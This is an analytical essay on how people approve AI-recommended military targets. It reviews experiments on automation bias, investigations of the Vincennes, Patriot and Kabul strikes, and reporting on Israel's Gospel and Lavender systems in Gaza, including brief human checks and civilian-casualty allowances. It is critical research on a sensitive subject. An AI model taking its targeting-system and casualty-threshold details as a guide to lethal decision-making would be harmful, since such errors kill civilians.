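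In the main comparison, the researchers planned to show participants intelligence about a target from either an AI or human analysts, according to *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the University of Haifa's outline of the project. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human analysts than when it came from the software. The difference was largest when many civilians were likely to be harmed. He adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias.

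In experiments by Shereshevsky's team, military personnel didn't defer to the AI merely because it was an AI. This finding challenges the common assumption that people will approve AI recommendations without scrutiny. Shereshevsky criticizes legal and ethical scholars for often making this assumption without citing evidence, and for overlooking research in which people grow reluctant to rely on machines as the risks rise.

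The results don't show that participants would have caught an error. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions recommendations that the researchers made wrong on purpose. If there were none, the study can't measure how often military personnel follow mistaken advice. Officers could trust software less than human analysts and still trust it too much. Suppose they approve 80 of every 100 strikes that analysts recommend and 70 of every 100 that software recommends. If only 60 of the software's 100 recommendations are sound, the officers have approved at least ten bad strikes.

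By the same reasoning, "aversion" may be the wrong word for the officers' caution, because they should approve fewer of the software's strikes if the analysts are more accurate than the software. Neither account gives the size of the difference, which matters because a gap of thirty percentage points would change a campaign and a gap of two hardly would.

Still, the pattern bears on whether review should be stricter when civilians are present. These participants appear to have applied a stricter standard to AI when more civilians were at risk, apparently without being ordered to. The reasoning about errors and harm supports doing so. But they applied less of this extra caution, or none, to the human analyst, even though an analyst's mistake about the garage would kill the same families.

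This may be because officers doubt that software can judge civilian harm, or worry about who will be blamed if it is wrong. People also tend to judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, so refusing a strike may feel safer than approving one on a machine's recommendation. An officer who refuses for that reason might reject sound recommendations as well as unsound ones.

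### What explanations do

In the second part of the Israeli research, some participants received more information about the basis for a recommendation. According to the abstract, such "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky makes the stronger claim that more detailed information eliminated the gap between AI and human sources. Both statements could be true if the remaining difference was too small for the researchers to distinguish from zero.

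A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better decisions. For example, explanations might raise approvals of the software's strikes from 60 to 70 in 100. If the ten additional strikes are on real rocket workshops, the explanations have corrected needless distrust, but if they are on repair garages, officers have dropped justified doubts. Researchers can distinguish these cases only with an experiment that includes both correct and mistaken recommendations.

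Research outside targeting suggests that explanations can either reduce or increase overreliance on AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that they can reduce it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti in which the most effective designs push users to think critically about an answer and verify it independently. Kahn and colleagues also warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

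For the garage, a useful explanation would give the analyst something to check. "The owner's phone called a known fighter 14 times" lets the analyst ask who has the phone now and what the calls were about. "High confidence, based on communications, movement and imagery" sounds more thorough but gives the analyst no specific claim to check.

### Trainee officers who decide whether to shoot

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues consider software that could be linked to a camera feed and quickly draw a soldier's attention to weapons, camouflage or military vehicles. In their experiment, 81 trainee officers each watched 12 video clips and decided whether to shoot. Neither correct nor incorrect AI labels had a significant effect on their decisions.

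The study may have been too small to detect an effect of incorrect labels, so the lack of a statistically significant result doesn't prove that trained soldiers ignore them. The 81 trainees made 972 decisions. Suppose that these were split equally between clips with no label, a correct label and an incorrect label, which gives 324 decisions of each kind. Suppose also that trainees made the wrong choice in 20% of the clips without labels and 25% of those with incorrect labels, a difference of about 16 mistakes. A study of this size would detect such a difference only about one time in three, and less often if some trainees were consistently better than others.

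The Australian result makes a very large effect less likely, but it doesn't rule out five extra mistakes in every 100 decisions, which would matter a great deal to the people who could be shot.

The labels may also have had little effect because the objects in the clips were easy to identify. A trainee who can clearly see that a man is holding a rifle or a broom doesn't need software to identify it, and probably won't believe software that gets it wrong. Another possibility is that the trainees decided mainly by their rules for using force, so knowing what a man was holding might not have settled whether to shoot him. Labels can also have opposite effects on different people. If some trainees follow a wrong label and others become more suspicious because of it, the average hardly changes.

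The experiment also didn't detect a benefit from correct labels. This matters just as much, because the case for giving soldiers such software is that it will help them make better choices. The experiment is weak evidence against either a large benefit or a large harm, for the same reason.

### Random advice about killing

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found much stronger signs of overreliance. They asked civilians to identify threats and decide whether to kill, then gave them an AI's opinion, which was random. When the AI disagreed, participants reversed their decisions more than half the time.

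Because the advice was random, this result is easier to interpret than a simple count of switches. The advice contained no information about the target, so following it would, on average, worsen the decisions of anyone who did better than guessing. Participants didn't know this, and those who were unsure may have been sensible to assume that the advice was informative. But a force may also not know that its system performs badly, and its reviewers would then have the same mistaken reason to defer.

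The participants in Holbrook's experiment weren't soldiers, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The West Point results suggest that officers might reverse themselves less often. Even so, Holbrook's experiment shows that people don't necessarily resist a machine's advice when the decision is about killing.

Kahn and colleagues summarise Paul Lushenko's survey research on American military personnel's attitudes to AI. In a 2025 experiment, Lushenko asked US military respondents to judge hypothetical uses of AI whose features varied. His 2024 study with Robert Sparrow covered cadets. The respondents tended to trust AI in principle but took a conservative view of when forces should use it and how closely people should oversee it.

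These survey answers matter for policy, since officers who want close oversight are more likely to insist on it. But they are poor evidence of how the same officers would handle a particular target nomination. An officer can favour strict human control in a survey and still confirm a wrong label late at night.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how easily participants could check the advice. In the rounds that Kahn and colleagues used to measure automation bias, the shape of the wings and tail was enough to prove the AI wrong. The researchers left out the harder rounds because participants couldn't verify the answer. Those rounds are the most like the garage, where a roof, a yard and some trucks don't reveal what is in the crates. The cadets' low error rate therefore applies when the reviewer has decisive evidence, and a force can't assume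 the same rate in a district where nobody can see indoors.

High stakes seem to make people more cautious about automated advice in some settings but not in others. The Israeli personnel grew warier of AI as expected civilian deaths rose, yet Holbrook's civilian participants deferred to random advice on whether to kill. Training might explain the difference, but so might the choice each group faced. The Israeli researchers compared AI with a human analyst, while Holbrook's participants could compare the machine's advice only with their own uncertain judgement. People may prefer an experienced colleague to an algorithm but still rely on the algorithm when the alternative is guessing.

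The cadets' response to claims about testing suggests that warnings and assurances could shift results in either direction. Orders could have a larger effect, but nobody in the aircraft experiments had a superior waiting for an answer. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures might require personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Individual officers could then follow many wrong recommendations without any personal bias, and the fault would lie with the commanders who wrote the procedure. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

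The effect of time pressure is difficult to isolate. In the nine-country experiment, people switched more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds varied both the time available and how much of the aircraft was hidden. Someone with seven seconds and a clear view of the tail may need less help than someone with ten seconds and no view of it. None of these studies establishes how much longer an officer would need to judge a building full of families as accurately as the cadets judged an aircraft.

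The most important difference between an experiment and work in a headquarters may be how many times people use the system. In the West Point study, the cadets made ten decisions each, and half of them finished the whole survey within 12 minutes. About half the advice they received was wrong, far more than any force should accept from a system in use. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. People who see frequent mistakes keep looking for them. If software is right 98% of the time and an analyst reviews ten nominations a day, the analyst will see one error a week on average, and may not recognise it. After a month of sound recommendations, checking the video again can feel like wasted effort.

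## Investigations of earlier mistaken attacks

Accident investigators study people who faced real threats, whereas participants in an experiment know that nobody will die if they get an answer wrong. Investigators can also often compare what witnesses remember with what the equipment recorded, and so trace how an error got past each person who could have stopped it. They can't determine from these cases how often errors get through, because nobody holds an inquiry when a reviewer correctly refuses to fire, and some mistaken attacks never come to light.

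In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they thought was diving at them, although the ship's system was recording that it was climbing. In 2003, US Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft after the Patriot systems misidentified the planes. In 2021, US forces in Kabul killed ten civilians in a drone strike after watching one of them for hours.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

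Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and shot it down, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared on their screen, apparently coming straight at them. The computer had misclassified the Tornado, which had just begun its descent, because its flight path met the criteria for such a missile. The crew sent an electronic signal that prompts friendly aircraft to identify themselves, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

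The Patriot software already counted the lack of a transponder reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the crew's check didn't separately confirm the classification, although it appeared to. Both depended on the Tornado's transponder, which had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit didn't display. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

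The British board listed eight contributory factors. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, but could have been much narrower for the known threat from Iraq. Crews had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had spent little time on false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

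US investigators emphasised the Tornado's transponder. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), they concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but found that the rules were one of the causes.

This was a case of automation bias, but nothing on the crew's screen contradicted the classification. The West Point cadets who rejected wrong advice, by contrast, could see the wings and tail of the aircraft.

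Eleven days later, on 2 April, two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier, as The Register (2004) reported. By then the Army had introduced new safety measures to put people firmly in control, according to Breaking Defense. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, explains in his book *Army of None* (2018) how they failed. Crews were keeping their launchers on standby, which prevented the system from firing by itself. When a false track of a ballistic missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, perhaps only to prepare for a decision, but the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired.

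Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches in the 2003 Iraq war, two of which (18%) hit allied aircraft. That figure doesn't measure how often crews accepted wrong classifications, because it leaves out cases in which the software mislabelled a friendly aircraft and the crew held fire. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, giving Patriot units possibly millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. Two errors in that many observations would be a very low rate.

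### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system combined radar tracking, displays and missile control. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

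| Time (GMT) | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft over the runway, 47 nautical miles away, sending the code that the control tower had assigned | They treated it as unidentified and "assumed hostile" |
| 06:50 | Climbing past 6,000 feet, with the same code | An operator saw a code linked to F-14 fighters, and another labelled the aircraft an F-14 on a shared display |
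| 06:51 | Climbing past 7,000 feet | They told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless the "F-14" turned away |
| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet, 20 miles away | Captain Will Rogers held fire |
| 06:53 | Climbing from about 11,000 to 12,000 feet | Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | About 12,400 feet, 12 miles away | Rogers turned the firing key five seconds into the minute |

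The F-14 label began when a separate identification device picked up the military code once, early in the flight, although the airliner never sent it. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had pointed the device at the airfield and its range setting didn't follow the airliner automatically. The operator also checked the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged the remark, but nobody else in the control room disputed the F-14 label.

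The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the console of the petty officer who made most of them would have shown the aircraft climbing. Medical specialists who examined the case suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening reject or misread information that doesn't fit. Rogers's main air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking his own console. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large display in front of him couldn't show altitude. He had known about the aircraft for about four minutes, but he decided to fire only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

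The tapes suggest another possible source of confusion. Two US ships had first tracked the airliner under different numbers, and the Vincennes's original number for it, 4474, was then dropped. By 06:51 a British ship was using 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator called up that aircraft's data for five seconds. The friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two of the Vincennes's crew later remembered the airliner flying at about 450 knots, but its real speed was about 380. They may have seen or heard the wrong aircraft's figures, though this is only a guess. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the investigators could not reconcile the reported descent with the data.

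Headquarters had also approved the attack, on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. Staff there had no time to verify the identification, so they relied on what the Vincennes had told them, and their approval added no independent information.

The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, were tracking the same aircraft and weren't in a gunfight. One officer judged it no threat to the Sides, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from it, and an operator thought it was carrying pilgrims. The operator recalled reporting this to a superior, who didn't remember hearing it, and the identification never reached the person who could have used it.

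The senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's report disagreed about how much the errors had mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the mistaken report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it had probably made no difference, because an unidentified aircraft that had left a military airfield, kept approaching and ignored warnings would have looked hostile anyway. He found no culpable conduct aboard the Vincennes and held Iran principally responsible, for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. The investigators had also recorded, however, that the Vincennes entered Iranian waters during the gunfight. Both Crist and Crowe were judging forces in their own chain of command.

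The Pentagon publicly faulted the air-defence adviser for not adequately verifying what he told Rogers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Crist had censured one officer, but the Secretary of Defense ordered him to withdraw the censure, according to US Department of Defense documents.

If Crowe was right, correcting the altitude reports would not have saved the airliner. The larger problem was that local guidance told crews to classify all aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", so an airliner had to show that it was harmless. Silence counted against it, even though a pilot might not answer because he wasn't listening to the emergency frequency or didn't realise that "unknown aircraft" meant his own. Crist said his command would correct the guidance.

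Crowe also recommended a stricter, more formal process for designating targets wherever airliners were flying, because civilians were present. He wanted a senior air-defence officer to confirm important reports, especially any that arrived just before the captain had to fire. Checking the altitude would have taken only a few seconds, since the adviser had the correct figure on his console.

### Two services, similar systems

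*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), from Georgetown's CSET, compares how the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis. The two systems have similar capabilities. Both can identify a track automatically, recommend that an operator fire, or fire by themselves unless someone stops them. But the services gave their crews very different instructions.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Critics said crew training relied more on rote drills than on judgement, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was not in automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the wrong classification. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated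 system".

The Navy gave people a larger role in identifying tracks. Several trained sailors helped identify each one, and they could do this manually even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft might malfunction. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can build automation bias into its training, doctrine and default settings, and that giving people the main role doesn't prevent accidents either.

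The conclusion about defaults is plausible, and the British inquiry into the Tornado supports it. But the comparison can't show which service's approach is safer. The accidents happened 15 years apart, against different threats, and nobody has counted how many correct and incorrect engagements each approach produced. The two approaches also overlapped, since crews following the same Navy manual had to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they couldn't get the right reply. Human control did little to protect an unidentified aircraft under that instruction.

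The CSET comparison also overstates what Aegis did in 1988 by saying that it identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft. Kahn and colleagues repeat this in their later West Point paper and describe the case as one of algorithm aversion. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". It recorded the height, speed and transponder code correctly, but its sensors gave no clear indication that the aircraft wasn't an F-14. The crew misread or ignored correct data and trusted one misleading signal from other equipment, but they didn't reject a recommendation to hold fire, because Aegis hadn't made one.

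How a mistake happened affects what a force should fix. Training a crew to trust the system more might help if they had overruled a correct answer. It would have done less for the crew of the Vincennes, who needed to recheck the aircraft's altitude and question a label their colleagues had typed in.

### How air defence differs from strikes in towns

Air-defence crews may die if they wait, so they have to decide before an approaching aircraft gets too close. Rogers wanted to fire before the aircraft came much closer than ten miles. A garage in a crowded district isn't moving toward anyone, so the need to decide about an incoming missile within a minute doesn't justify deciding that quickly about a building.

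The evidence is different too. A screen showed Flight 655's altitude, so anyone who looked could have determined whether it was climbing, but no console shows whether crates in a garage hold rockets or brake pads. An air-defence crew firing over open water also has few bystanders to consider.

Some of these failures could happen in much the same way in a headquarters on land. An analyst could treat a resident's lack of a known job as a sign of membership in an armed group, as the Patriot crew treated the missing reply as a sign of a missile. A commander could approve a strike based only on the summary from the team that proposed it, as headquarters did for the Vincennes.

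### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, US forces hit a car in a crowded Kabul neighbourhood after watching it for about eight hours. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. US forces had received intelligence warnings of another attack, possibly with a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul.

The team followed a white Corolla driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. After he stopped near a compound they associated with the Islamic State's Afghan branch, they interpreted much of what he did as preparation for an attack. They thought he was loading explosives, but security-camera footage obtained by the New York Times showed him and colleagues filling containers with water. Shortly before 5 p.m. he drove into the courtyard of his home. The team fired one missile, which killed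 Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, presented his review of the strike that November. He called it an honest mistake and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in carrying out the operation, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes). The drone video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch. Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time unless someone was looking for one. The full report is classified, so outsiders can't check how he weighed these causes.

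The team watched the car on video for eight hours without seriously testing whether it was the right one, so they didn't correct their first mistake. To counter confirmation bias, Said recommended procedures such as giving someone the job of challenging the team's conclusions. He also recommended better checks for civilians before a strike.

General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake a week after the New York Times published its findings. The inquiry depended partly on where the strike happened, because reporters could visit the house, speak to relatives and collect camera footage. A similar error in a remote village might never have led to a public inquiry, so the known cases probably overrepresent places that journalists can reach.

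In his public findings, Said attributed the mistake to people and didn't mention AI as a cause. AI-assisted targeting should therefore be judged against human review that makes mistakes like this one. Software that detected the child might have prevented the deaths, but software that searched for white Corollas near suspicious buildings could have led the team to the same wrong car sooner. In later cases, such as the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, it would also be a mistake to assume in advance that either software or people were responsible.

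The error rate of human targeting can't be estimated from one strike, and a lower rate per strike would not by itself show that AI protects civilians. Suppose a team working without AI strikes ten targets a month and gets two wrong. If software halves the error rate to 10% but lets the team strike 100 targets a month, the team will make ten mistakes a month instead of two.

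## Reports from Gaza on how AI recommendations were approved

Much of what outsiders know about how people approve AI-recommended targets in a real war comes from Gaza. On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded with a bombing campaign and said that AI helped it produce targets faster. Anonymous intelligence officers have since described very brief checks on people and homes that software had recommended as targets. The IDF denies much of what they say.

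### What the three systems reportedly do

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. According to the Washington Post's December 2024 investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, it uses hundreds of smaller algorithms, which search intercepted communications, satellite images and social media, to produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. An analyst vets each target, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation with the magazine's sister publication Local Call, reports that the Gospel also recommends attacks on the homes of suspected fighters, and that each home's file gives the number of civilians an attack would probably kill.

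+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reports that the Lavender system is trained on the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. It then gives most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 based on whether they share those characteristics. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise the score, and so can changing phones or addresses often. Officers decide how high a score makes someone a potential target.

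Human Rights Watch (2024) compared these reports with a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division. He described a tool for "finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes is either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give an algorithm a list of suspected members and unlabelled data on a much larger population, and it picks out the people who most resemble the suspects. Without a confirmed list of civilians, the developers can't easily tell how many it picks out by mistake.

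Where's Daddy tracks the phones of people the military has already marked and alerts officers when those people enter a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses such a tool, but not how it works. The organization considers phone location too inaccurate to establish who is in a house, particularly during a war, when people swap, lend and lose their phones.

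All three are decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons.

### What the officers described

The 2023 investigation drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, and the 2024 one on six officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. None gave their names, and describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. The Guardian published similar claims, but its report isn't independent confirmation, because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

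According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred Lavender names by hand about two weeks into the war, and found that 90% had been correctly linked to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the intelligence behind each name. At its peak, the list included about 37,000 people.

A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, and only to check that the target was a man. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed groups' military wings have no women. B. could usually tell the target's sex from a voice. "I had zero added value as a human," he said. His check would catch a fighter's wife using his old phone, but not the fighter's brother or teenage son. B. said phones that had passed to another man accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes.

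Besides the 20-second check, approval of a strike depended on how many civilians it was expected to kill. One source said officers could accept up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter, and another said 15. The army on several occasions accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a battalion or brigade commander. A source put the figure at about 300 for the strike that killed Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, in October 2023.

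These limits changed from week to week. B. said that officers barely counted civilians in the first week, that the limit for junior fighters then fell to five, and that the army raised it again because a limit of five prevented strikes on most homes when the whole family was inside. Even five was high by earlier standards. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, told the Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level target. The US general Peter Gersten said in 2021 that in the campaign against the Islamic State, the limit for a low-level commander had typically been zero.

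The officers' dates are hard to reconcile. The army reportedly approved wholesale use of the lists two weeks into the war, but one officer said the mass bombing of junior fighters happened only in the first week or two. Another said that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. The two officers may have served in different units or remembered the order differently. If the first officer is right, the 20-second check may have applied to only a few days of mass strikes.

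### How many targets the army struck

In early November 2023 the military announced a total of more than 12,000 targets, but news outlets differed on what the total counted. Defense Mirror's *Over 12 000 Targets in Gaza Attacked IDF*, citing an Israeli Air Force post on social media, reported that the military had attacked that many. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* said in its headline that the military had identified that many. According to the Post, the military made the announcement on 2 November and in it credited the Gospel with helping to bomb all 12,000 targets.

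The military's running totals fit the first version. The IDF (2023) reported striking more than 11,000 targets by 1 November, and its *Daily Recap* (2023) gave a total of more than 14,000 by 8 November. If forces had struck 12,000 targets by 2 November, the 27th day of the war, they had averaged about 444 a day.

It is much less clear how many of those nominations came from software. A Unit 8200 commander said data science had helped the military hit 450 targets in the 11-day war of 2021, which is 30% of the 1,500 that +972 counts for that war. The IDF's *32,000 Air Targets Struck* (2024) lists about 32,000 targets struck from the air in six months of the later war, but only about 3,600 that the intelligence directorate's target centre had marked since the war began. Taken literally, this means most of the targets came from lists drawn up before the war or from other units, though software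 may have helped with those too.

The 3,600 figure is also hard to reconcile with Ynetnews' report that military intelligence had tripled its target bank by early November. If tripling brought the bank to 12,000, analysts had added about 8,000 targets in under a month. The two figures may be counts of different things. The 12,000 figure is good evidence of how fast the bombing was, but it doesn't help much in judging how much of the bombing depended on AI.

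### The military's reply

In its response to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of people forces could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Commanders must also weigh expected military advantage against expected civilian harm for each target, and the IDF said they don't do this by category. It rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

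Much of this reply concerns what the directives require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if some units ignored the directives, but they contradict each other on two points. A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilians for every junior fighter is an assessment by category. The Unit 8200 presentation described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and choosing a cut-off. Regardless of what the IDF calls the software, that is a prediction about who is a militant.

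According to RUSI, a British defence institute, the IDF says it aims for a "complete match" between the Gospel system's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike. This is a strong safeguard only if analysts reach their own conclusions before seeing the system's. The IDF's description doesn't cover how the system creates a target or what happens when the two recommendations differ.

The IDF also told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm and made targeting more accurate. That is possible, especially for finding tunnels and buried launchers. A former military leader said software that compared years of satellite images could do a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst can check the software's findings by looking at the same images to see whether the ground has changed, but it is much harder to check whether someone with a high score belongs to Hamas.

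### What the Washington Post added

The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, who described reviews that varied far more than B.'s account suggests. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock at the target centre early in the war, and vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took them from three minutes to five hours.

Other details in the Post's reporting support +972's account. Two people said that analysts had needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that the army cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without confirming Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at times the only check was that the target was male. The Post's sources were also mostly anonymous, and some may have been the same people who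 spoke to +972, so the agreement between the two investigations is evidence for these claims but not conclusive.

On eight-hour shifts, the centre's 300 soldiers work 2,400 hours a day. Spending half an hour on each of Lavender's 37,000 names would have taken 18,500 hours, or about eight days of the whole centre's time. Five hours on each would have taken 77 days. The soldiers had other work, and not all of them were analysts. By this rough estimate, the army could not have investigated everyone thoroughly at that pace, but staffing limits did not require it to cut checks to 20 seconds. One intelligence source told +972 that it wasn't worth an officer's time to verify a junior fighter.

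Senior commanders had even less information, because the daily reports they read didn't indicate whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. One former official doubted that the people preparing the reports knew. An internal audit found that some of the software for processing Arabic got the meaning of key slang wrong, and Unit 8200 had been cutting the Arabic specialists who could have caught such mistakes.

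The estimates of civilian harm had similar weaknesses. The soldier's unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Its analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower and divided the total by the district's normal population. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. Because the rate covered the whole district, it didn't show whether a particular building was occupied. For example, if 2,000 phones were still connecting in a district of 10,000 residents, the rate would be 20%, and a block where 60 people were sheltering would get the same green light as an empty one.

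Phones were a poor measure of occupancy even before the war, when Gaza had about 1.04 million active mobile subscriptions for its 2.3 million people. Unless the software corrected for this, the formula would have given an occupancy of about 45% even when everyone was home. By the time analysts were using it, many people couldn't charge their phones because Israel had cut the power. Human Rights Watch also found what appeared to be military planning data in the source code of an IDF evacuation website, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the figures.

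### What a 10% error rate would mean

A reasonable first guess is that ten per cent of the 37,000 names on the list, or 3,700, were wrong, but the real number could be much higher.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the sample size. If staff checked 300 names and found 30 mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 14%, or 2,600 to 5,100 people.

A larger problem is that the list changed after the check. B. said officers lowered the cut-off on days when they ran out of targets, and that Lavender then started to mark police officers and civil defence workers as targets. People with lower scores resemble known fighters less, so a larger share of them are likely to be misidentified. If 10% of the 20,000 highest-scoring names were wrong and 30% of the next 17,000 were, the list of 37,000 would contain 7,100 errors.

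Small changes in the share of civilians wrongly marked matter because fighters were such a small part of the population. If Lavender scored everyone in Gaza and made 3,700 mistakes, it wrongly marked about one civilian in 600. At one in 200, it would have wrongly marked more than 11,000 civilians.

The result also depends on what the staff counted as correct. They reportedly checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, not whether the law allowed an attack on them. A source who worked with Lavender's developers said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. If the staff used an equally broad definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official, makes this point in Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target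 Palestinians*. She adds that moving house often, one of the features treated as suspicious, describes almost everyone in a displaced population.

Israel's estimate that Hamas had about 30,000 members gives another rough check on Lavender's list of 37,000 names. Even if the list included every Hamas member, about 7,000 names, or 19%, would belong to other people. Some of them could be members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which the estimate leaves out. But Lavender surely missed some Hamas members, so the number of other people on the list would be larger.

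None of these figures gives the number of people wrongly attacked. The army didn't strike everyone on the list. It had to find them at home, and the expected civilian toll had to be below the current limit. Officers also said the army did not bomb junior fighters in high-rises because it wanted to save expensive bombs. The 10% figure excludes mistakes made after Lavender identified a target. Lavender could correctly identify a fighter, but the strike could still miss him because his brother had his phone or because he had gone out again before the bomb fell. Counting wrongful attacks would require identifying who was targeted and who died in each strike.

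### Too much trust, or rules that accepted the errors

There are two main explanations for what the officers describe. They may have trusted the software more than was justified, or they may have followed rules under which its errors and the expected deaths were acceptable. Most of the reported facts fit one explanation better than the other.

| Reported fact | If officers trusted the software too much | If the rules were permissive |
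|---|---|---|
| They checked only that the target was male | They stopped looking because the software was usually right | Their orders asked for nothing more |
| The army adopted the lists after finding 10% errors | Fits only if commanders thought the lists were better than they were | Commanders knew the rate and accepted it |
| Officers lowered the cut-off when targets ran short | Fits if they assumed the accuracy would hold | Superiors were demanding more targets |
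| Some soldiers attacked without any confirmation | Fits if their orders required a check | Fits only if local commanders had dropped the check |
| The army allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths per junior fighter | Explains nothing | Explains it directly |

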